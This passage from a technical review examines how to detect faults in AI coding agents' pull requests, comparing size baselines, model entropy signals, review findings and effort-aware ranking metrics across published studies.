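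When an agent writes the code, the number of developers in a file's history doesn't reliably indicate how many people have understood the file. If 20 people give tasks to the same agent account, the history shows one developer, but if they all commit the agent's work under their own names, it shows 20.

Cyclomatic complexity is calculated from the code alone, so it is measured the same way whoever wrote the code. Complex code is usually expected to have more faults because people lose track of too many branches, but this reason may not apply to an agent in the same way. A function's complexity is still relevant to how long people will take to check it.

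### Tests on agents' pull requests

Several studies have used measurements available when an agent's pull request is opened to predict review effort, acceptance or deletion, none of which is the same as a fault.

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 33,707 pull requests from agents would be in the top 20% by number of reviews and comments. Their features included lines added and deleted, files changed, file types and description length.

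| Test data | AUROC, size alone | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|
| Later requests | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Requests from unseen repositories | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Size alone did almost as well as the full model on later requests, but much worse on unseen repositories, where the other features added 0.18. A model with only one feature normally ranks requests by that feature, so it learns little that is specific to one repository. The drop for size therefore probably comes from differences between the two sets of test requests, and it shows how much the same baseline's value can vary with the sample.

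Dao and colleagues also tested their model among requests of similar size. For requests under 51 lines, it had an AUROC of 0.96, but only 3.5% of the requests in its top-ranked fifth needed high review effort, compared with 0.9% when ranking by size. Few small requests need much review, so even a good ranking has low precision. For requests between 124 and 324 lines, the full model raised precision from 33% to 50%. The number of requests in these groups matches the set of later requests, so the results probably come from that set and the gains may not hold for unseen repositories.

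A request can receive many comments because its description is unclear or reviewers disagree about the design, and a request with a serious fault can receive none.

Pull request acceptance is harder to predict than some published scores suggest. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reported an F1 of 0.958 for a random forest. But maintainers merged 91.8% of the requests, so always predicting "merged" gives an F1 of 0.957. The AUROC was 0.676, and fell to 0.609 when the researchers used equal numbers of human and agent requests.

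The lengths of the title and description were among the most useful features for predicting acceptance, ranking above most measurements of the code. Size and churn were more useful for predicting effort, but the model explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues point out that reviewers' availability and delays in automated checks also affect these outcomes. Acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness because maintainers may reject working code they don't want and merge code with unnoticed faults.

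Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, tried to predict which functions and methods that agents had added in a pull request would disappear before the merge. They collected 12,343 of them, all in Python, from 1,664 merged requests. Of these, 2.6% were missing from the final version of their request. The researchers excluded those lost because a whole file was deleted, which lowered the figure to about 1.6%.

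A random forest with 23 features had an AUROC of 0.871 and a recall of 82.5%, but a precision of only 4.9%. A reviewer would have to check about 20 flagged methods to find one that was later deleted. The most important features were the number of words in the method's name and its length in characters and tokens. Cyclomatic complexity was among the 23 features but not among the ten most important.

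GPT-4o, an older model, read the same methods and had an AUROC of 0.621. In one case it predicted that a method would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the method was deleted. Whether a project needs a piece of code often depends on what else the project contains. Watanabe and colleagues warn that developers may delete a method because requirements change or existing code already does the same thing. Their cross-validation apparently didn't keep methods from the same request in the same fold, so their trained model's AUROC could be lower on new requests.

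### How length can make entropy look informative

Scores based on a model's least certain tokens tend to rise with the length of a change, and this alone can make them seem to detect faults. Suppose half of a team's changes are 50 tokens long and 10% of those are faulty, while the other half are 500 tokens long and 40% of those are faulty. As in the earlier example, one token in a hundred has high entropy whether or not the code is faulty, and the signal flags any change with at least one such token.

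It flags 39.5% of the short changes and 99.3% of the long ones. Because 80% of the faulty changes are long, it flags 87% of them. Only 40% of the sound changes are long, so it flags 63% of those. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC is

0.5 + (share of faulty changes flagged − share of sound changes flagged) / 2,

which is 0.62 here. Within either length, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the signal has no connection to faults except through length. Simply ranking the changes by length gives 0.70.

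Sums of log probabilities depend on length even more directly, since every token makes the total more negative. Averages don't necessarily grow with length, but size can hide a signal that would be useful among changes of the same length. This happens if long changes have more faults but also contain a lot of predictable boilerplate, which lowers their average entropy.

### Measuring what a model signal adds

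A fair test asks how much a signal improves predictions that already use size and churn:

1. Label changes from many projects and set some projects aside for testing.
2. Choose a cutoff date. Train only on changes from before it, and test only on changes from after it in the projects set aside. The training labels must also have been available by the cutoff.
3. Fit a baseline that predicts faults from lines added, lines deleted, relative churn and the number of files. Include markers for new files and test code.
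4. Fit the same kind of model again with the signal added.
5. Compare the two models' AUROCs on the same test changes.

With a logistic regression, a simple version of the second model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(1 + lines added) + b₂ ln(1 + lines deleted) + b₃ ln(files) + c × signal,

where p is the probability of a fault. The baseline leaves out the last term. The logarithms keep a few enormous changes from dominating the fit.

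Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.72. Token entropy has an AUROC of 0.68 alone and raises the baseline to 0.725, while a second signal has only 0.60 alone but raises the baseline to 0.76. The second signal is much more useful because it finds faults that the baseline misses, even though entropy would look better in a table that listed each signal separately.

The baseline has to be strong. In the comparison on Apache projects, a logistic regression on 12 metrics did worse than the number of added lines alone, and a random forest did better than both. A signal tested only against the logistic regression could appear to add information that better use of the existing metrics would have provided. The team should therefore try several simple baselines on the training projects and keep the best.

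Testing on unseen projects prevents the detector from scoring better by recognising a repository where faults are common. The test changes should also be later than the training changes, because ordinary cross-validation mixes old and new changes and so lets the detector train on changes made after the ones it is tested on. A team that will retrain the detector on its own code can instead test on later changes in its own project, but the result will apply only to that project.

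Changes from the same project resemble each other, so the uncertainty of the gain depends more on the number of projects than on the number of changes. A team can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole projects with replacement many times and recomputing the difference in AUROC each time. KG-Commit's average gain of 0.017 over JITLine wasn't statistically significant across 11 projects, so a team that tests a signal on three or four projects can expect to detect only large improvements.

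Most studies of token probabilities and hidden states have used short benchmark programs, which have no churn or file history. The AUROCs from those studies therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.75 for lines added on Apache commits, and they don't show how much adding the signals would improve predictions based on lines added.

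## What code review finds and misses

Size and file history can be computed without reading the code, but a reviewer who reads it can notice that a loop runs once too often or that a parser has an unsafe default. The problems that human or automated reviewers report in a change, called review findings, are therefore an alternative to model signals for detecting faults. They are also tempting as labels for training a detector, because projects already have thousands of them.

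### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Projects often reject pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that projects merged 71.5% of them. They sampled 600 of the rejected requests and assigned a main reason to the 562 they could still open.

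| Main reason for rejection | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 40.6% |
| Duplicate of another request | 142 | 25.3% |
| Failed automated build or tests | 99 | 17.6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4.3% |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 | 3.4% |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 | 2.7% |
| Other, such as a wrong branch or a licence problem | 35 | 6.2% |

Only 133 of the 562 rejections were mainly about whether the code worked, and automated checks accounted for 99 of those. In the other 34 (6% of all rejections), the main reason was a person's judgement that the code was wrong or incomplete. No category covers security, so the study can't show how often reviewers reject vulnerable code. A request closed as a duplicate may also have contained a fault that nobody looked for.

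Merge rates also varied with the agent and the kind of work. Projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but 43% of Copilot's, and 84% of documentation changes but 55% of performance improvements. A detector trained to predict rejection could do fairly well by recognising the agent and the kind of task, without learning anything about faults.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests, leaving out any that only bots had reviewed. They found clear signs of failure in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had a workflow reason, such as a newer request that replaced them, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

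These shares show that rejection would be a poor label for faulty code. Suppose a team counts every rejected request as faulty, but the code in the workflow cases was sound. Even if every unexplained rejection was for a real fault and every merged request was sound, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.71, according to the formula given earlier for random labelling mistakes. If the code in the unexplained cases was sound too, the measured AUROC would be 0.61.

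Acceptance isn't much more informative. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged requests and found that 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. When reviewers did step in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, build configuration or project conventions, not the core behaviour of the code.

### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments aren't about faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected human review threads from popular open-source projects. They removed those that were very short, written by bots or rejected by the developers, and had a language model classify a sample of 8,639. Only 865, about one in ten, described a bug that the developers later addressed. The others included remarks on style, naming, tests and refactoring, and concerns that the discussion had resolved.

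The mixture of topics matters when someone counts findings to compare AI and human code. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) gives 10.83 issues per AI-co-authored pull request and 6.45 per human one, based on 320 AI and 150 human requests. The counts come from the automated reviewer that CodeRabbit sells, so they depend on that tool's sensitivity and the size of each request as well as on the quality of the code.

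If the tool raised one issue per 30 lines regardless of author, AI requests averaging 325 lines and human requests averaging 194 would produce almost exactly these figures. A size difference like this is plausible, because the gap between the median Claude Code request and the median human one was much larger in the data described earlier.

The total also combines formatting issues with issues in how the code behaves. Readability issues were more than three times as common in AI requests as in human ones, logic and correctness issues were 75% more common, and security issues were up to 2.74 times as common. The last two figures are more relevant to faults, but they still only count the issues one tool reported per request. CodeRabbit had to infer who wrote the code, and it treated any request without signs of AI involvement as human. If some of those requests contained AI code, the real gap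 in findings would probably be larger.

### How many known faults automated reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench to test reviewers on faults alone, using bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The public part has 1,000 tasks, half with bugs that reviewers caught before the merge and half with bugs that surfaced later. For the later bugs, the researchers used the SZZ algorithm to find the pull request that introduced each one and a language model to discard doubtful matches. In a manual check of 40 bugs, 37 were real and detectable from the available context.

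The reviewing agent gets the repository and the change, isn't told that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. A panel of three models then decides whether any of the top five findings matches the known bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The best overall result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months.

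Agents' results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from a large company's private repositories, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large or mixed changes, and on bugs that can't be understood from one place in the code. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some agents believed misleading descriptions or comments. Prompts that encouraged exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

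*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. It traces 174 issues from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that seem to have introduced them. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about 33% of the known defects. GPT-5.2 found 46% of high-severity defects and 27% of medium-severity ones.

Weaker models are one likely reason for the gap between the two benchmarks. Another is that the main systems in CR-Bench-v2 reviewed the diff (the lines added and removed), with or without a round of self-criticism, while the agents in CRBugBench could explore the repository. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Yang and colleagues had a model check their own SZZ matches, it discarded 37% of them. CR-Bench-v2 also relies on `git blame`. It keeps only issues that trace to a single request, but some of those requests may not contain the defect.

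Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. The judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that asks its developers whether they like a tool's comments could therefore greatly overestimate how many faults it catches.

### Precision, cost and who runs the test

GitHub's *ReviewBench* (2026) is an open benchmark for automated reviewers. It contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using one model. GitHub used these results and live experiments to design three levels of review for Copilot:

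| Level | How it works | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and another checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight reviewers, and another checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Voting in Lite has a similar weakness to agreement among repeated answers, which it resembles, because a bug that only one reviewer notices may never reach the developer. A checking reviewer can look for evidence instead. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled that case.

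The estimated shares depend on which issues are counted. Foma (2026), a note by an AI agent that queried the ReviewBench leaderboard in October, reports that the top entry, an earlier version of Balanced, found 26% of all confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%. The note is a less reliable source than GitHub, but a large gap between the share of all issues found and the share of critical bugs found would not be surprising.

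Precision can be far lower when an agent comments freely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested reviewers on AACR-Bench, whose reference list combines human comments with model-written ones that people validated. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max had a recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% to 8%. The paper's own tool had a recall of 12% to 20% and a precision of 25% to 38%. A correct comment missing from the reference list counts as a false alarm, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher.

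Results also depend on who runs the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that the review tool Greptile caught 82% of the bugs in its maker's benchmark but 45% when a rival tested it on the same repositories. DeepSource is also a vendor, but the gap is a good reason for a team to test reviewers on past bugs from its own projects.

Studies of review in practice are less encouraging than the best benchmark results. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by automated agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Automated review may not have caused the difference, because people may have ignored requests they didn't want. The researchers also examined 98 closed requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of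 the automated feedback was useful.

Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily help a human reviewer find serious faults either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who were given model-written reviews reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

None of these results can be compared directly with the AUROCs of model signals. CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2 contain only changes with a known defect, so they can't measure how often a reviewer would flag a sound change. Copilot's Max level averages about two findings per review, so a rule that flagged every change with a finding might flag most changes. To use findings as a risk score, a team would need to weight them by severity or confidence and test the score on sound changes too.

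### What silence means

A confirmed review finding can be a good label for a faulty change. Changes with no findings are harder to label, because the code may be sound, the reviewer may have missed a fault, or nobody may have read the code.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) suggests that the last case is common. Reviewsaur, which sells a review tool, examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals contained no words and that 509 came faster than anyone could have read the diff. Reviewers gave pull requests of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. Even a careful reader may not follow the code. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

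Uneven attention can teach a detector the wrong lesson. Suppose one line in a hundred is faulty in both small and large changes, but reviewers find 60% of the faults in small changes and 15% of those in large ones:

| Where the lines are | Lines | Real faults | Faults reviewers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty 200-line changes | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Five 2,000-line changes | 10,000 | 100 | 15 |

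A line-level detector trained on the reviewers' reports would learn that lines in small changes are four times as risky. If it used only this pattern, its AUROC would be 0.65 measured against the reports and 0.50 against the real faults. Testing it on more review findings wouldn't reveal the problem, because those findings have the same bias.

A detector that scores whole changes would still rank large ones as riskier, because large changes in the example average three reported faults and small ones average 1.2. This fits the earlier finding that size predicts review effort. But large changes actually average 20 faults and small ones two, so the reports greatly understate the difference. Reviewers' attention can also vary for reasons other than size. If they read the payment code closely and skim the internal tools, a detector will learn to flag payment code even if the tools have more faults.

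Filtering review comments removes mistaken warnings and remarks about style, but it can't recover faults that nobody reported. LangChain, which built a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench, found raw review comments too noisy to use as labels and kept only a curated set. A team can reduce the bias by choosing some changes at random for a close reading, whatever their size or location, and by treating unread changes as unlabelled instead of sound.

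### Whether reviewers and model signals miss the same faults

A model signal is most valuable to a team with good reviewers if it flags faults that they miss. Suppose 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer finds 64 of them, and a signal flags 50 of them. If the signal's flags are unrelated to what the reviewer finds, it will flag about 18 of the 36 faults the reviewer missed, which raises the total to about 82. If it mostly flags faults the reviewer also found and adds only six, the total is 70.

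No published study seems to measure this overlap. The closest evidence compares reviewers with each other. In CRBugBench, the best agent did worse on bugs that surfaced after the merge than on those that people had caught in review, which suggests that some faults are hard for both people and agents. But it still found nearly two thirds of the later bugs, so people and agents don't miss all the same ones. The two sets of bugs also came from different changes, and some of the later bugs may have escaped only because nobody read the code. The gain from combining two models on ReviewBench suggests that the two models' misses also differ somewhat.

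The overlap probably depends on the kind of fault. A person who knows what the code is for may spot a mistake that the model generated with high confidence, but an automated reviewer that uses the same model may make the same mistake. An agent that misreads a request may also write a description that matches its faulty code, and a reviewer that relies on the description will miss the fault.

A team could measure the overlap between its reviewer and its model signal by running both on the same changes, each labelled faulty or sound by hidden tests or close manual inspection. It should then take the changes in which the reviewer found nothing and compare how often the signal flags the faulty ones and the sound ones. If the signal flags 20% of both groups, it adds nothing to the review. If it flags 50% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones, it is finding faults that the reviewer missed.

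## Counting the reviewer's effort

AUROC counts every change as one item, whether it has 10 lines or 400, though the longer one could take a reviewer all afternoon. Effort-aware evaluation scores a ranking by how many faults it helps a reviewer find for a given amount of inspection work. This can reverse AUROC's ordering of the methods.

### Ten changes ranked three ways

Suppose ten changes with 1,000 lines in total are waiting for review, and five of them are faulty:

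| Change | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 400 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The reviewer has time for 200 lines, or 20% of the total. They read the changes in ranked order, stop at the first one that doesn't fit in the remaining time, and find the fault in every faulty change they finish. The team can rank the changes largest first, smallest first, or by a model signal that gives the order D, G, F, C, I, A, E, B, J, H.

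Largest-first has the highest AUROC, 0.72, because it puts 18 of the 25 faulty-sound pairs in the right order. The model signal gets 17 right, for 0.68. Smallest-first is the reverse of largest-first, so its AUROC is 0.28, much worse than guessing.

The results are very different if the reviewer can read only 200 lines. Largest-first starts with A, which is twice that length, so the reviewer doesn't finish any change. With the model signal, the reviewer reads D, G and F (170 lines) and finds two faults. With smallest-first, the reviewer reads J, I, H, G, F and E and also finds two faults.

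Smallest-first does well because small changes are less likely to be faulty but have more faults per line. In the example, three of the five largest changes are faulty, in a total of 860 lines, compared with two of the five smallest, in a total of 140.

### The effort-aware measures

**Recall at 20% effort** is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer finds within 20% of the total effort. Kamei and colleagues define effort as the number of lines a change adds and deletes. The 20% limit comes from studies that found about 80% of faults in 20% of the files, though Fu and Menzies (2017) say in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* that there is "nothing magical" about it.

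**PofB20**, the proportion of bugs found with 20% of the effort, counts faults instead of faulty changes. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024) explains that the two measures are equal if each faulty change has exactly one fault. If A had three faults, the model signal would still find two of the five faulty changes (0.40), but only two of the seven faults (0.29).

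**Popt** covers every possible budget. Plot the share of faulty changes found against the share of lines read, and take the area under the curve. Then compare this area with those of the best and worst possible orders:

Popt = 1 − (best area − area of the ranking) / (best area − worst area).

In the best order, the reviewer reads the faulty changes first, from smallest to largest (I, F, D, B, A). In the worst, the reviewer reads all the sound changes first and then the faulty ones from largest to smallest. The best order has an area of 0.737 and the worst 0.114. The model signal's order has an area of 0.555, so its Popt is 1 − (0.737 − 0.555)/(0.737 − 0.114), or 0.71. Random orders have an average Popt of 0.5.

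**Initial false alarms** are the sound changes a reviewer reads before reaching the first faulty one. Huang, Xia and Lo proposed this measure in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2018) because developers tend to abandon a tool whose first few warnings are all wrong. Huang, Xia and Lo also measure the share of changes a reviewer has to inspect within the budget.

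| Measure | Largest-first | Model signal | Smallest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Recall at 20% effort | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Popt | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Initial false alarms | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes completed within the budget | 0 | 3 | 6 |

No single row is enough to choose a ranking. Smallest-first has a higher Popt partly because Popt includes results at budgets this reviewer doesn't have. Largest-first has no initial false alarms, but the reviewer would have to read 400 lines to find the first fault.

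All of these measures count a fault as found once a reviewer has read the faulty change, but reviewers miss many faults, especially in large changes. The measures also give every fault the same weight, so a misspelled label counts as much as a leaked password.

### The cost of opening a change

For each change, a reviewer has to read the description, open the files and work out what the code is for. Counting only lines leaves out this work, so it underestimates the effort of reviewing six small changes compared with one large change of the same total length. Suppose the extra work takes as long as reading 30 lines per change. Reviewing the ten changes then takes as long as reading 1,300 lines, and 20% of that is 260.

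Reviewing in the order given by the model signal still finds two faults, because D, G and F now require reading 110, 70 and 80 lines, exactly 260 in total. Smallest-first finds only one, because J, I, H and G use up 210 lines and F no longer fits. The ranking by Popt also reverses, with 0.70 for the model signal and 0.67 for smallest-first.

This advantage depends on the size of the charge. A reviewer using either ranking finds two faults if the charge is at most 20 lines per change, and one if it is above 30. A team should therefore test several charges on far more than ten changes.

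Huang and colleagues asked 54 professional developers whether 30 changes or ten would take longer to review if each set modified 300 lines in total. Of the developers, 69% expected the 30 changes to take substantially longer, 11% expected about the same time, and 20% expected the ten larger changes to take longer. Those who chose the 30 changes mentioned switching between tasks and having to read more of the surrounding code, while those who chose the ten said that large changes are harder to understand. These are opinions rather than measured times. They support counting some extra effort for each change, but they don't show how much.

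### The dispute over simple rankings

Researchers have argued about these measures since 2013, when Kamei and colleagues tested their just-in-time models with a limited budget. When they ranked changes by predicted risk and read 20% of the modified lines, they found only 5% of the faulty changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones. Reading changes in random order would have found about 20%. The same logistic regression had found 64% of the faulty changes with no limit on reading.

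Ranking by risk fails under a budget, as largest-first does, because the riskiest changes tend to be large. Kamei and colleagues therefore trained a second model, EALR (effort-aware linear regression), to predict faults per modified line. Its target is 1 divided by the number of modified lines for a faulty change and 0 for a sound one. EALR raised recall at 20% effort to 28% in open-source projects and 43% in commercial ones, or 35% overall.

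Predicting faults per line can also reverse a metric's relationship to faults. In the commercial projects, changes that touched more files were more likely to be faulty but had fewer predicted faults per line.

In 2016, *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* reported that many rankings made without labels did better than trained models. Each ranking sorts changes by a single metric, from lowest to highest. One of the best puts changes to the smallest files first. On six open-source projects, its average recall at 20% effort was 0.43, compared with 0.31 for EALR, a trained model.

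Fu and Menzies reproduced these figures almost exactly but disagreed with the conclusion. The original analysis had combined the projects. When Fu and Menzies looked at each project separately, only two to six of the 12 single-metric rankings had a higher recall than the best trained model, and about half did worse. Without labels, a team can't tell which metric will work on its project. Fu and Menzies's method, OneWay, tries all 12 metrics on past labelled changes and keeps the best, and its average recall was 0.42.

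Fu and Menzies say that their paper "repeats and refutes" the earlier result, which seems too strong. OneWay still sorts by a single metric, and its recall was no better than always reading changes to the smallest files first. Labels helped rule out bad metrics, but a team that already knew to start with small files would have gained little from them. Fu and Menzies themselves say that the trained methods weren't outstandingly better.

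Huang and colleagues instead examined how much reviewer effort the extra recall requires. The table shows their averages over the same six projects. They trained each model on two months of changes and tested it on two later months.

| Ranking | Recall at 20% effort | Popt | Popt, first 20% of effort only | Share of changes inspected | Initial false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EALR | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 33% | 1 |
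| Smallest files first | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 60% | 53 |
| OneWay | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 52% | 65 |
| Smallest changes first | 0.66 | not given | not given | 86% | 68 |
| CBS+ | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 33% | 1 |

Starting with the smallest files finds about 40% more faulty changes than EALR, but the reviewer has to inspect more than twice as many changes. On average, they would read 53 sound changes before reaching the first faulty one. That number was much higher in the largest projects, with 137 in Mozilla but only two in Bugzilla. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which most practitioners wouldn't accept a tool whose first ten suggestions were all wrong.

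Inspecting the smallest changes first gives by far the highest recall, but it means inspecting 86% of the changes with 20% of the effort, counted in lines. Many of those changes modify only a few lines, and some, such as file renames, modify none, so they use almost none of a budget counted in lines.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called CBS+ (short for classify before sorting). It first uses a trained classifier to select the changes that are probably faulty, then sorts them by risk divided by size. It sorts the remaining changes the same way and puts them at the end. CBS+ has the best recall in the table apart from reviewing the smallest changes first, and it avoids the extra false alarms of that approach.

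Suppose the model signal gives the ten changes, in its original order from D to H, scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. When they are ranked by score per line, the first five are I, J, G, F and D, and the reviewer finds three faults in 195 lines. With CBS+ and a threshold of 0.5, J moves to the end because its score is 0.30, and the reviewer finds the same three faults after reading just four changes.

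However, dividing by size can make a ranking unstable. Guo and colleagues give the example of a small change whose predicted risk falls from 0.02 to 0.01. This hardly affects classification, but it halves the risk per line, so the small change drops below a very large one and recall at 20% effort falls from 1.0 to 0.67. To reduce this instability, they rescale the risk so that it is never below 0.05. In tests on 72 datasets with 16 types of classifier, this gave the best overall recall and Popt of the five ranking scores they compared. But it brings the ranking closer to smallest-first, so the team should check how many false alarms it adds.

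The dispute is therefore more about what counts as effort than about whether to use labels. In the table, smallest files first has the best Popt, but CBS+ has the best Popt within the first 20% of effort. These comparisons use human commits from 1996 to 2010, so the exact figures shouldn't be expected to hold for agents' changes.

The same problem probably affects model signals. A score based on the least likely token tends to rise with the length of the code, so ordering a review queue by it could work about as badly as ranking by predicted risk did for Kamei and colleagues. Dividing the score by review effort is easy, but most published AUROCs for model signals don't measure how well that would work.

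### Whether effort follows lines

The number of lines is only a rough guide to reading time. Huang and colleagues mention changes that add the same copyright notice to many files, which a reviewer can check in a moment. Suppose 360 of A's 400 lines were such notices, and only the other 40 counted as effort. The total effort would then be 640 lines and the budget 128. The reviewer would find one fault under each of the three orders used before, so this assumption about A alone would remove the model signal's advantage over largest-first.

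Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2025), in *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics*, show that this problem is general. Effort can be measured in lines or in cyclomatic complexity. The reviewer can read the same number of items at every budget under both measures only if each item takes up the same share of the total under both. This happens only if complexity is exactly proportional to lines. Otherwise, the number differs at some budgets, whichever model produced the ranking.

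They then measured the differences on old NASA projects, using the same ranking and changing only how much effort each module takes to read. The table shows the share of faulty modules found with 20% of the effort.

| Project | Effort follows lines | Effort follows complexity |
|---|---|---|
| PC3 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| PC4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| PC1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| MC2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The same ranking of PC3 looks worse than random order by one measure and about twice as good by the other. With modules ranked by risk per line instead, the choice of measure still mattered, but its effect varied by project. When effort was measured by complexity, the share rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for one project and fell from 0.59 to 0.49 for another.

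Lavazza and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone took to read the modules, so their results don't show which measure of effort is right. They cite a study by Shihab and colleagues in which complexity was more closely related to effort than the number of lines was. They also suggest that the right measure depends on the task, since the effort of reading code may depend mainly on its size and the effort of testing it on the number of branches.

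A team can avoid this choice by timing its own reviews, since the measures work with any reliable figure for the effort each change takes, including minutes. For agents' changes, timing test code and generated files separately would be sensible, because a 400-line change that is mostly tests may take much less time to review than 400 lines of new logic.

### Changes that arrive one at a time

A ranking also assumes that the reviewer can see the whole queue before choosing. In most projects, changes arrive throughout the day, and someone has to decide about each one before seeing the next. Bludau and Pretschner (2024) argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that effort-aware tests overstate how useful predictors are because the tests ignore time.

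One proposed measure is how much work a team can skip while still reviewing nearly all the faulty commits. On average, prediction models let reviewers skip 46% of the sound commits while still reviewing 95% of the faulty ones. Skipping those commits saved only 20% of the avoidable effort, presumably because the commits that were easiest to recognise as sound were also small.

The ten changes show the same pattern. To find all five faults with the model signal, the reviewer has to read as far as B and can skip only J and H. These two make up 40% of the sound changes but only 14% of their lines (35 of 255). Reviewing the smallest changes first would save nothing, because the largest change, A, is faulty. A team that must catch almost every fault should therefore expect much smaller savings than it might infer from recall at 20% effort.

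### Ranking lines by how surprising they are

The closest precedent for comparing a model signal with an established method at equal effort is a 2015 paper by Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* used a language model to rank lines of Java code, most of which people had presumably written. The simple model estimated each token from the few tokens next to it. The researchers trained it on the other files in the project and let it adapt to repeated patterns in the file being scored.

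Their entropy, which differs from token entropy, is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens actually on the line, so it measures how improbable those tokens are under the model. In one example from Netty, a networking library, a developer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. The faulty line had an entropy of 5.96 bits, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1.6%. The fixed line had an entropy of 1.34 bits, which corresponds to about 40%.

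Across ten projects and 8,296 bug-fix commits, faulty lines were more surprising than other lines. The difference was about 1.7 bits when the fix removed at most two lines, but only 0.8 bits when the researchers included fixes that removed up to 30. Larger fixes probably also remove many lines that aren't part of the bug.

Ranking lines by raw entropy was only 17% better than random order when the budget was 5% of the lines. Some types of line, such as method declarations, always have high entropy because they introduce new names. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line with others of the same type and gave more weight to types that had often been faulty in the past. This made the ranking more than twice as good as random order, but it also relies on the project's fault history as well as the model.

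They compared this version with the static-analysis tools PMD and FindBugs on releases of five Apache projects. In one test, the language model could select about as many lines as each tool flagged. The model did slightly better than the tools when the test left out large bugs and gave only partial credit for marking some of a bug's lines. Under the other conditions, there was no significant difference.

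Ray and colleagues combined the methods by keeping PMD's priority levels and sorting the warnings within each level by entropy. This ranking beat both static-analysis tools used alone and was about as good as the language model overall, slightly better on two of the five projects and slightly worse on one.

The method missed faults that resembled existing code. In one case, a developer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. Because the copied text already existed elsewhere, the faulty line had low entropy, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

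### When the model scores its own code

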